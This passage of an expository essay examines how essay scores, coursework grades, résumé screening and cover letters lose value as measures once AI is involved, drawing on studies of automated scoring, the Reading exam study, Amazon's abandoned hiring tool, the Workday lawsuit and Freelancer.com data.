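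The strongest models may do much better. On 50 of the American essays, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached an agreement of 0.748 with the human marks, about the same as a second person. With so few essays, the true figure could be from about 0.59 to 0.85. Rangel and Davalos analysed the effect of length only for the 18 downloadable models, so it is unclear whether Fable's higher score reflects better judgement of writing or closer attention to length.

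Agreement also varies with the essays and the kind of mark. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five models in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. The best agreement was 0.601 on the collection that Rangel and Davalos used, where each essay has a single overall mark. It was 0.321 on essays by learners of English, which had separate marks for six traits such as grammar and cohesion. Models were often harsher than people on grammar and conventions, so surface style can still affect a score too much.

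Some newer systems are much harder to fool with padding. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scorer that their company had built from GPT-5 models and a statistical fit to human marks, which it used to mark short answers about handling situations at work or college. When they repeated the full text of each of 545 answers, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82 out of 5. The same repetition had raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale in an earlier system without a large language model. The new scorer also heavily penalised answers to the wrong question. However, adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average to 3.28. The original answers averaged only 54 words, so the results may not apply to full essays.

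E-rater still gives a lot of credit for polish. Hao (2026), in the ETS article *AI-assisted Writing*, reports that it gave AI-written essays higher scores than human markers did. Hao says this does not make e-rater flawed, because among human writers good grammar and structure often went with good reasoning. But the result does mean that e-rater was measuring reasoning indirectly, which is the weakness Perelman had described.

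### Automated marking in state tests

In spring 2024, a scoring engine and human markers in Texas scored 9.69 million written answers in reading and language arts, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The engine alone scored about 72 percent of them. People marked the rest, which included a random sample, unusual answers and answers the engine had scored with low confidence.

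Like e-rater, the engine learns from human-marked answers. Andrew Ho, a Harvard education professor who advises the state, stresses in the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* that it is not a chatbot. In 2024 the contractor refitted it during the testing period to match how people were marking that year's answers, then judged it by its agreement with them. This keeps the engine up to date, but it can also let a habit shared by the human markers pass into millions of scores without lowering the agreement figures.

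Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that schools made 64,489 requests to re-mark reading answers in spring 2026, up from 21,620 the year before. People did all the re-marking and raised more than 13,300 scores. Of the scores that went up, computers had originally given 58 percent and people 42 percent.

The computers did roughly three-quarters of the marking, but their scores made up a smaller share of these corrections. That doesn't prove the computers were more accurate, because Menchaca doesn't report how many of the challenged scores came from them, and people had been given many of the hardest answers to mark. The schools also chose which scores to challenge, so the corrections can't give an error rate for all the answers. But the 42 percent does show that many of the disputed marks were human ones, and the engine learns to predict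 human marks.

*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a temporary technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's state tests. This problem was simpler because it came from the software, not the human marks.

ETS's defence of e-rater relied partly on a person also reading each GRE essay. That protection is weaker in Texas, where most answers get a human reader only if the engine flags them or the random sample includes them. Government Technology reports that New Jersey has also moved away from having both a person and a machine evaluate each piece of writing.

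Attali and Burstein recommended comparing automated scores with other evidence of writing ability, not only with human marks on the same essay. In 2006 they knew of just two studies that did this. In one, a rival program's scores correlated with a multiple-choice writing test and teachers' judgements about as well as human essay marks did. In the other, e-rater's scores were somewhat less closely related to how well students wrote outside the test than human marks were.

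## Coursework written by chatbots

Even an excellent marker can judge only the essay, not who wrote it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students have been able to get a passable essay from a chatbot in seconds. The chatbot does what its user asks, so it is not at fault in the way e-rater was. Any fault lies with the student, who may have broken a rule, and the university, which chose to treat unsupervised work as evidence of what the student can do.

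### The Reading study

In summer 2023, researchers submitted AI-written answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) report in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* that the university set up accounts for 33 invented students. The researchers used these accounts to submit 63 scripts by GPT-4, almost unedited. Real students submitted 1,134. Some exams required four short answers in two and a half hours, and others a 1,500-word essay in eight hours. Students could use books and the internet, but not AI. The markers did not know about the study.

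The markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI scripts, so 94 percent went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two of those four cases. The AI scripts scored on average just over half a degree class higher than the real ones (a British degree class is about ten percentage points wide). Only 16 percent of real scripts beat the median AI mark. The exception was a final-year module where AI did worse than most students, but it had only three AI essays. Some real students had probably used AI too, so the comparison was not purely with unaided work.

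The markers may have judged the text fairly. Their marks were wrong only as a measure of what the 33 students had learned, because those students did not exist.

### Grades and learning since then

The Reading study shows what students could get away with but does not measure how many tried. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) examines later effects on real grades, using about 507,000 enrolments in 319 courses at a large Texas university from 2018 to 2025. Chirikov used course outlines published before ChatGPT's release to work out what share of each course's tasks involved writing or coding, which chatbots do well. After the release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of such tasks than in a course with none. These tasks made up 24 percent of the average course, which implies an effect of about 3 percentage points.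 The actual share of A grades rose from 44 to 48 percent between 2022 and 2025.

In courses where homework counted for less of the grade, the estimated effect was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. It was 16 points larger where homework counted for more. If students had simply learned more, their exam marks should have risen as well. *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, by Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, found that AI also raised grades at an Israeli university, especially for weaker students. This narrowed the grade gaps that employers rely on to compare students.

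AI may have reduced learning as well as inflating grades. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied an online mathematics platform used by schools and colleges. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. Over the same period, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, also relative to graph problems, rose by 85 percent on unsupervised placement tests but fell by 25 percent on supervised ones.

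So the measure improved while the target got worse. The estimated fall of 25 percent is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 44 percent. Most of the researchers also work for McGraw Hill, whose platform supplied the data. Still, it is hard to think of a change in teaching or the student population that would push supervised and unsupervised results in opposite directions.

A class at Brown University had a larger gap, but it is weaker evidence because the two scores come from different exams. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that a take-home economics midterm averaged 96 percent, compared with 65 to 80 percent in earlier years. The professor, Roberto Serrano, noticed that many students had used the same convoluted proof as ChatGPT. He held the final in person, and the average was 48.6 percent, the lowest in the course's history. According to Fortune (2026),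 Serrano had made the midterm a take-home because many students were still traumatised by a deadly attack on campus, and that trauma may have affected their results on the final too.

AI does not always harm learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which students with access to AI learned more in the same amount of time, and did better on unaided tests immediately afterwards and a week later. UMass Amherst reports no measurable difference in exam scores between 29 economics students who could use AI and 28 who could not, although groups this small could hide a modest effect. Study time may explain part of the disagreement, because the first experiment held it equal, whereas students on the mathematics platform were free to finish sooner, and did.

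### Cheating as a threat to validity

Universities usually treat unauthorised AI use as misconduct. *Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) argues that universities should treat it mainly as a threat to validity.

The researchers argue that cheating is bad because a university certifies what its graduates can do, and cheating makes the certificate unreliable. They think this is a better reason than two common ones. The first is that cheating gives the cheat an unfair advantage, but if a university marks everyone against fixed standards, one student's undeserved A does not lower anyone else's mark. The second is that cheats miss out on learning, but so do students who spend their evenings at a part-time job, and universities don't punish them for it. If the problem is unreliable certificates, cheating belongs with other things that cause it, such as an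 exam format that prevents some capable students from showing what they know.

On this view, using AI is unacceptable when it threatens the validity of an assessment. An assessment that depends on students not using AI but can't stop them is not much use for high-stakes decisions. Withholding credit for an ability that a student has not demonstrated is part of assessment, not a punishment. Universities should avoid rules that students will probably break, because markers will then judge the work on the false assumption that students followed them.

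This argument is persuasive about what universities should fix, but less so about fairness. Employers and graduate schools compare applicants' grades, so an honest student can lose a place to someone with an undeserved A. Dawson and colleagues accept that graduates who lack the required abilities devalue their classmates' degrees. Universities also need some evidence of who did the work before withholding credit, even if they call the problem one of assessment. And a student who submits a chatbot's essay after a clear instruction not to has deceived the marker, even if the university should have known not to rely on the essay.

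### Telling students the rules or changing the task

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, distinguish two kinds of change to assessment. *Discursive* changes are instructions that students are free to ignore, such as "traffic light" schemes that tell them how much AI they may use. *Structural* changes alter the task itself, for example by moving it into a supervised room. They say that universities rely mostly on instructions and suffer from an "enforcement illusion", because the traffic light schemes resemble real traffic lights but provide no way to catch anyone who ignores them.

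Some evidence suggests that instructions help a little. Dawson and colleagues cite research linking honour codes, in which students promise not to cheat, to very small reductions in cheating. Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, thinks *Talk is cheap* overstates its case. If most students want to learn and follow the rules, telling them the rules helps, and clear rules also make it easier to handle misconduct fairly. But markers still can't tell which students complied, so a mark for unsupervised work remains hard to interpret.

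### Was take-home work already invalid?

If take-home essays were already a poor measure of learning, chatbots only exposed the problem. The essays did have a known weakness, because students could get someone else to write them. *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education* (2018) combined 65 studies going back to 1978, in which an average of 3.5 percent of students admitted paying someone to do an assignment. In samples from 2014 onwards, the average was 15.7 percent. The increase may partly reflect a general rise in students admitting to cheating, but most of the surveys probably underestimated how many students paid for work.

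Others got help from friends or relatives without paying. Curtis estimates in *1 in 10 uni students submit assignments written by someone else* that 8 to 11 percent of Australian university students had submitted other people's work, and that universities failed to catch over 95 percent of them. Markers therefore missed ghostwriters about as often as the Reading markers missed GPT-4, although Curtis's figure is for students and the Reading figure is for scripts. *Evidence for the reliability of coursework* explains that by 2012, pupils taking GCSEs (the exams that most pupils in England sit at 16) already did their coursework in the classroom, partly to prevent cheating.

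On these figures, a large majority of students still did their own work. The more useful test is whether unsupervised marks predicted supervised ones. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, compared the two for about 2,000 students in 18 courses at one university. The students took supervised exams in the first half of the term and unsupervised ones at home in the second, after American campuses suddenly closed in March 2020. The correlation between supervised and unsupervised scores was 0.59, or 0.64 in courses with mainly open-ended questions.

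The correlation could not have been perfect, because the two halves covered different material. In terms when both halves had supervised exams, it was 0.74, so the correlation with unsupervised exams was about 80 percent of what one could reasonably expect. Chan and Ahn treat supervised exams as the standard, although those also have flaws. They studied exams rather than coursework, and the correlation for essays written over several weeks may have been lower.

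Unsupervised work tended to get higher marks. *Coursework Marks High, Examination Marks Low* compared marks in six subjects at four British universities. Coursework marks were higher by about a third of a degree class in English and history, and by up to two-thirds in subjects such as law and biology. A higher average does not by itself make a measure invalid. Chan and Ahn's *Reply to Newton* (2023) points out that a university can correct for the higher marks by moving the grade boundaries, as long as the students stay in roughly the same order.

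In a simple model, essay marks track ability less closely as more students cheat. Suppose marks on honest essays have a correlation of r with ability, and a fraction p of students submit essays whose marks are unrelated to ability but have the same average and spread. The overall correlation is then (1 − p)r. If r is 0.6, it falls to 0.54 when 10 percent of students do this, and to 0.12 when 80 percent do. The real effect also depends on which students use AI and how. Times Higher Education (2025) reports a survey in which 88 percent of British undergraduates had used AI in some form for assessments, but that includes students who only asked it to explain something.

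Unsupervised assessment therefore looks more like the invented measure B, which was useful until AI came along, than like C, which never worked. Students who wanted someone else to do their work had to pay a ghostwriter or find a willing friend, which kept p fairly low until chatbots removed those obstacles. The claim that take-home work was already worthless goes well beyond the evidence, though universities had reason to worry about such work before 2022.

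Essays also served to make students practise. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 1,000 students practised mathematics, some with unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those with access did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI. The effort AI saved them would evidently have helped them learn. The same is probably true of writing, but this experiment did not test it.

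### Detecting AI text

Institutions could keep the take-home essay and use software to detect AI writing. Scarfe and colleagues collected error rates for the detectors available in 2023. OpenAI withdrew its detector, which recognised only 26 percent of AI-written text. Turnitin, which sells software for submitting and marking assignments, at first claimed to catch 97 percent, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. It later acknowledged that results differed in real use, and that false alarms were more common when its software judged less than 20 percent of a document to be AI-written. Other researchers found that detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones.

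Even if Turnitin's original figures were right, some of the accused students would be innocent. Suppose that chatbots wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. A detector that catches 97 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest work would flag 97 chatbot essays and 9 honest ones, so about one in twelve of the accused would be innocent. If it caught only 26 percent, about one in four would be innocent. A university might tolerate these errors if a flag led only to a conversation with the student, but not if it led to expulsion. GPTZero, which makes another detector, said in 2023 that universities should not use its results to punish students.

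These figures are too old to show how well current detectors work, since both the detectors and the chatbots have changed. Even with better detectors, a student could rewrite a chatbot's text or take only its argument, and an honest student would have no easy way to disprove a false alarm. Dawson and colleagues add that a detector may give markers false confidence in the essays it does not flag.

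### Supervised and oral assessment

The other repair is to change the measure so that students must show their ability in person. Evidence from 2026 suggests that supervision limits the effect of AI on marks. In Chirikov's data, grades barely changed where homework counted for less, and Rismanchian and colleagues found that students rushed word problems only on unsupervised tests. Marks may be alarmingly low at first, because supervision can't restore what students failed to learn beforehand.

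Supervised exams have weaknesses too. Dawson and colleagues cite Australian evidence that students got other people's help more often in exams than in assignments. They knew of no peer-reviewed evidence that remote supervision by webcam detects cheating effectively, and of some evidence that it does not. A timed exam also doesn't test whether students can research a question and revise a long argument, which a university may want to know. It may reward students who write quickly, as Perelman's figures on short writing tests suggest. Scarfe and colleagues note that take-home exams are easier for some students with mental health conditions or caring duties, and that in-person exams cost more and put pressure on university space.

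An oral exam can test whether students understand the essay they submitted, without giving up the long essay. Its main drawback is the staff time it takes. In one of the Reading modules, 250 students each wrote an essay, and questioning each student for fifteen minutes would take one examiner more than 60 hours. Examiners would also know whom they were judging, whereas marking at Reading was anonymous.

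Universities are nevertheless shifting towards oral and in-class assessment and away from detectors. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026) describes a June 2026 report on this shift by EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education. Universities' preference for the new formats doesn't show how well they work. Chirikov offers some indirect support for them, since grades did not rise more in courses with more oral presentations. But a student can recite a presentation that a chatbot wrote, so unscripted questions are probably a better safeguard.

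The University of Sydney combines the two approaches. Its "two-lane" system has secure assessments, which students take in person under controlled conditions, and open ones, in which they may use AI freely. This lets the university certify unaided ability without supervising every piece of work. Corbin and colleagues warn that teachers must also redesign the assignments they label "open". They suggest following the student's work as it develops and linking several assessments together. Carrigan, who ran a large postgraduate programme, doubts that universities can do this reliably without small classes and stable relationships between teachers and students. In large classes, he says, teachers have to follow the work through digital platforms, which brings back the security problem they were trying to solve.

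## Résumé screeners trained on past hiring decisions

A résumé screener can learn from recruiters' decisions much as e-rater learned from human marks. Anyone who doubts an old mark can reread the essay, but an employer can't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The best-known screener of this kind is one that Amazon built and abandoned.

### Amazon's abandoned tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Amazon's engineers began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. They built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

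Amazon's models gave little weight to skills that most applicants had, such as programming. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon had noticed the problem by 2015. Its engineers edited the models to treat these terms neutrally, but the models could still have discriminated in other ways.

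The project may have ended for reasons other than bias. The models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and their results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

It's also unclear how far Amazon's recruiters were to blame for the bias, because Dastin does not say what outcome the models learned to predict. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that software which looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. This could happen even if the recruiters had been fair. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied, and recruiters hired one in ten of each. A model that scored résumés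 by how closely they resembled those of the 80 men and 20 women hired would mark down résumés containing the word "women's". A model that predicted each applicant's chance of being hired would learn to ignore the word, unless recruiters had treated women differently for using it.

### Performance is known only for the people hired

Employers want to know who will do the job well, but a label such as "hired" records only a recruiter's decision. An employer could instead train the model on performance ratings, much as the makers of the health-risk score moved from predicting costs towards predicting illness. But the employer has ratings only for the people it hired, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

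The invented numbers below show how past hiring decisions can mislead a model trained on them. In this example, recruiters are wary of applicants with a gap in their employment history and hire them only if they are outstanding at interview.

| | Applicants | Would do the job well | Hired | Hired and did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in employment | 100 | 30 (30%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| No gap | 900 | 360 (40%) | 90 | 54 (60%) |

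A model trained only on the hired people's résumés and ratings will learn to treat a gap as a good sign, although applicants with gaps are less likely to do well. The model estimates P(does well | résumé, hired), but the employer needs P(does well | résumé). These differ if recruiters relied on something that predicts performance but isn't on the résumé (here, the interview).

An employer could fill in the missing labels by hiring a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. Few employers would pay for that, and the new labels would still be supervisors' opinions.

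### How well employers choose

Psychologists who study hiring methods have the same missing data. If an employer hires only people who did well in an interview, the interview scores of its staff will be close together, and their correlation with performance will be lower than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists correct for this with a formula:

r_c = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, r_c is the estimate for all applicants, and U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among those hired. If r is 0.30 and U is 1.5, the estimate is 0.43. But if the two spreads are actually equal, the correct estimate is 0.30.

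Sackett, Zhang and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis, discussed in their 2023 paper *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, found that earlier reviews had applied statistical corrections wrongly and often overstated how well hiring methods predict job performance. The revised correlations with job performance are 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability, and only about 0.07 for years of job experience. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists, notes that structured interviews may therefore replace cognitive ability as the best predictor.

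Assuming bell curves again, about 64 of every 100 people in the top half on a structured interview will be in the top half for performance. For years of experience, it's about 52. Each correlation is for a single selection method, so they don't show how good Amazon's recruiters were. But experience is one of the easiest things to read off a résumé, and long before adopting AI, an employer that relied heavily on it was using a measure that barely predicts performance.

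Past hiring decisions can also reflect prejudice. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American employers and assigned the applicants' characteristics at random. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names than those with distinctively white names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

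The racial gap varied a lot between companies. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues could identify 23 individual companies as discriminating, using a method that should keep false findings to about 5 percent or less. Men and women did about equally well on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. A model trained on one firm's decisions could therefore learn a bias that would not show up in an average for the whole economy.

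The experiment recorded only whether employers replied, so it can't separate the recruiters' influence on those decisions from that of any software they used. It also couldn't measure job performance, since the applicants did not exist. It does show that employers' choices partly reflected something irrelevant to the job, and a model trained on such choices could predict them better by using it.

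### Whether software makes discrimination easier to find

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that software can make discrimination much easier to prove, because investigators can examine the whole process behind a decision. Human recruiters make decisions mostly in their heads, and may not know their own reasons. Kline and colleagues needed tens of thousands of applications to find out how employers responded to names. Someone with access to a screening model can change only the name on a résumé and compare the two scores.

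An auditor can also write résumés for which the right result is known. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) did this for 14 job descriptions from India, generating résumés with every required qualification on the assumption that a language model should at least shortlist them. This avoids the problem of missing labels for rejected applicants, but it tests a screener against the job description, which may be a poor guide to who would do well.

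Amazon's experience supports the argument. Within about a year, its engineers had traced part of the bias to a single word, which they would have struggled to do with a group of human recruiters. But the public found out only in 2018, from anonymous sources. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the benefits depend on having suitable requirements in place.

Without such requirements, software can hide discrimination from the people it affects. Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin that applicants might never know an employer had used an automated tool, so suing would be very hard. Eight years later, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gave the same reason why so few people had sued, although surveys found that more than 80 percent of American employers used AI in hiring.

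Another objection is that software can spread one flaw across many employers. When discrimination is concentrated in certain companies, applicants they reject can try elsewhere. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will reject only about one qualified applicant in 3,000. If they use the same screener with the same settings, all five will reject the same one in five.

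Buying from different suppliers may not help much. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine language models score 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with each other. Agreement was easier to reach because the candidates for each job included both strong and moderate matches, and it is welcome if the rankings are right. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low will probably do badly with the others too.

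### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering whether people who applied to different employers can sue together over the same software. Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully more than 100 times to companies that used its platform. One disputed feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives ratings such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

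The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases as Amazon's tool did. Workday disputes this, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case continue on a theory of "disparate impact", which covers neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group.

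In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that they share one central question, whether Workday's system disadvantages older people, even if some employers rely on its recommendations more than others. In June 2026 she let the claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps.

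More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

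Workday denies that there is a shared flaw. It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, that each customer chooses whether to switch the features on, and that employers make the decisions. It adds that the plaintiffs reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

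This last point weakens any argument that relies on the rejections alone, but it isn't strong evidence that the features were harmless, because most applications fail anyway. In 2024 employers made about 27 million offers through Workday's recruiting software in response to more than 356 million applications, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, a moderate bias would be hard to see in a list of rejections.

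A comparison of scores for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would be better evidence. But Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it. Investigators can use the transparency that Kleinberg and colleagues describe only if someone has kept the relevant records and is required to hand them over.

### Models that prefer their own writing

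An employer can avoid copying its recruiters' habits by screening with a general-purpose language model, which does not need to be trained on the employer's past hires. But the model may have other faults, such as *self-preference*, a tendency to favour text it wrote.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models favour their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. For each résumé, a model read everything except the opening summary and wrote a new one. The same model then saw only the two summaries of the same person, the original and its own, and chose the stronger.

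Bias here means the probability that the model chose its own summary minus the probability that it chose the other. For most of the larger models, this was between 67 and 82 percentage points after the researchers allowed for differences in writing quality, which means these models chose their own summaries about 84 to 91 percent of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

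Pagan and colleagues found a much smaller effect in newer models that scored cover letters. When the models also saw the candidate's CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the largest self-preference, 0.22 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost out to weaker ones because of which model had written their letters.

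The two results are compatible. A model that rated its own summary 7.1 and the other 7.0 would choose its own every time, so a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large gap. The CV also gave the newer models better evidence than style. Pagan and colleagues compared AI-written letters only with each other, while Xu and colleagues found the most consistent bias against human writing. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons between models, DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference.

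An employer's past decisions can't explain why a model prefers one description of a person to another of the same person, so this fault is in the model. To reduce it, Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its substance. They also tried combining a model's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These fixes reduced the bias against human writing by 17 to 63 percent across the models tested.

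The best fix depends on why models favour their own text. Xu and colleagues think the models implicitly recognise it. Pagan and colleagues trace most of the preference to ordinary features of style, such as how readable a letter is and how closely it matches the job advertisement. If Pagan and colleagues are right, telling a model to ignore who wrote an application will have limited effect, and employers would do better to give the model more facts about the candidate.

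## Cover letters written with AI

Employers who screen applications with language models also receive many that were written with them. Cover letters are the best evidence so far that AI does more than expose measures that were already flawed. Two teams of economists studied records from the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, covering the periods before and after AI could write the letters. Both found that well-tailored letters lost much of their value to employers.

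### Why a letter can stop being informative

The economist Michael Spence published a model of signalling in 1973, in which a signal is credible if able people can send it more easily than others can. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies this model to job applications.

Suppose half of the applicants for a job are able, and an applicant who the employer believes is able can expect to earn an extra $3 from applying. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant $1 worth of time and a less able one $5 worth, perhaps because the less able one has to look up what the job involves. Able applicants gain $2 by writing such a letter and the others would lose $2, so only the able ones write them. The employer can then be sure that anyone who sends a tailored letter is able, even if nothing in the letter proves it.

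If a chatbot reduces both costs to zero, everyone sends a tailored letter. Each letter's writer now has only an even chance of being able, so the employer has no reason to pay extra to applicants who send one. The same would happen if the letter cost everyone $1, because the letter is informative only when the two costs differ.

AI could make cover letters more informative if it helped able applicants more than others. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged the writers' expertise. When writers could use ChatGPT, the evaluators' errors rose by 4 to 9 percent on average. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators judged them more accurately.

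In Cowgill and colleagues' model, an evaluator's average squared error is (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between expertise and pitch quality, and σ² is the variance of expertise. A fall in ρ from 0.60 to 0.55 would be enough to raise this error by 9 percent, so the average loss of information in the experiments may have been fairly small.

### What tailoring was worth to employers

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal that serves as a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

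To measure tailoring, they had a language model mark each letter 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the freelancer understood its goal and had avoided boilerplate. The other four were about general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring score was

s = (18/28) × (2 × marks on the five job-specific questions + marks on the four general ones)

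so it ran from 0 to 18. If a letter was more than 96 percent identical to another by the same freelancer, it got no marks on the job-specific questions. In a check on a small sample, the language model's scores were as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

The table compares jobs posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with jobs posted after late March 2024. All four results are observed patterns in the platform's records.

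| | Before ChatGPT | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that improved the chance of being hired as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| The same price cut for one standard deviation more reputation on the platform | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Increase in a hired freelancer's chance of finishing with a five-star rating, per point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

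The dollar figures come from a statistical analysis of which applicant each employer chose, controlling for price, reputation, country and how quickly the freelancer found the job. Employers valued tailoring 42 percent less in 2024. Galdin and Silbert write that the signalling mechanism collapsed, but $14.85 is still substantial for jobs of this size.

The records also include the time freelancers took between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. The same freelancer's letters tended to be more tailored when they took longer, and hired freelancers who had spent longer applying were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Spence's model would predict this if tailoring reflected effort and effort correlated with ability. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to be less tailored.

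Employers can pay for an uninformative signal, so the five-star ratings are better evidence that the letters were informative. But tailoring explained only about 1.3 percent of the variation in who finished with five stars, a correlation of about 0.11. That is closer to the invented measure C, which never worked, than to B, which worked until AI arrived. The true correlation was probably higher, since the ratings cover only people employers had chosen, partly for their letters. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the counterexample, in which a weak but real signal became nearly useless for predicting how the job would go.

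### Who gets hired without the signal

Nobody can observe a freelancer's ability directly, so Galdin and Silbert used an economic model to estimate who would lose work if letters carried no information. They assumed that more able freelancers find it easier to put in effort, and inferred each freelancer's ability and minimum acceptable price from the time they spent and the price they asked. They fitted the model only to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market as if writing took no effort and letters carried no information.

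In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent, partly because employers relied more on price. More able freelancers tended to need higher pay, so they found it harder to compete. Employers were no worse off overall, since the lower wages made up for hiring less able workers.

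These figures depend on the assumption that time spent on a letter reveals ability. They also describe a market in which letters are worthless, but employers still put some value on them in 2024. In the actual records, the share of jobs that freelancers completed hardly changed after ChatGPT's release. That doesn't rule out a decline in the ability of the people hired, because AI may have helped weaker programmers finish their work.

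### The platform's own writing tool

In April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that wrote tailored cover letters. Only freelancers on its more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used this to study the tool's effects in 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

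Their main method was *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much two groups changed:

effect = (after − before, with access) − (after − before, without access)

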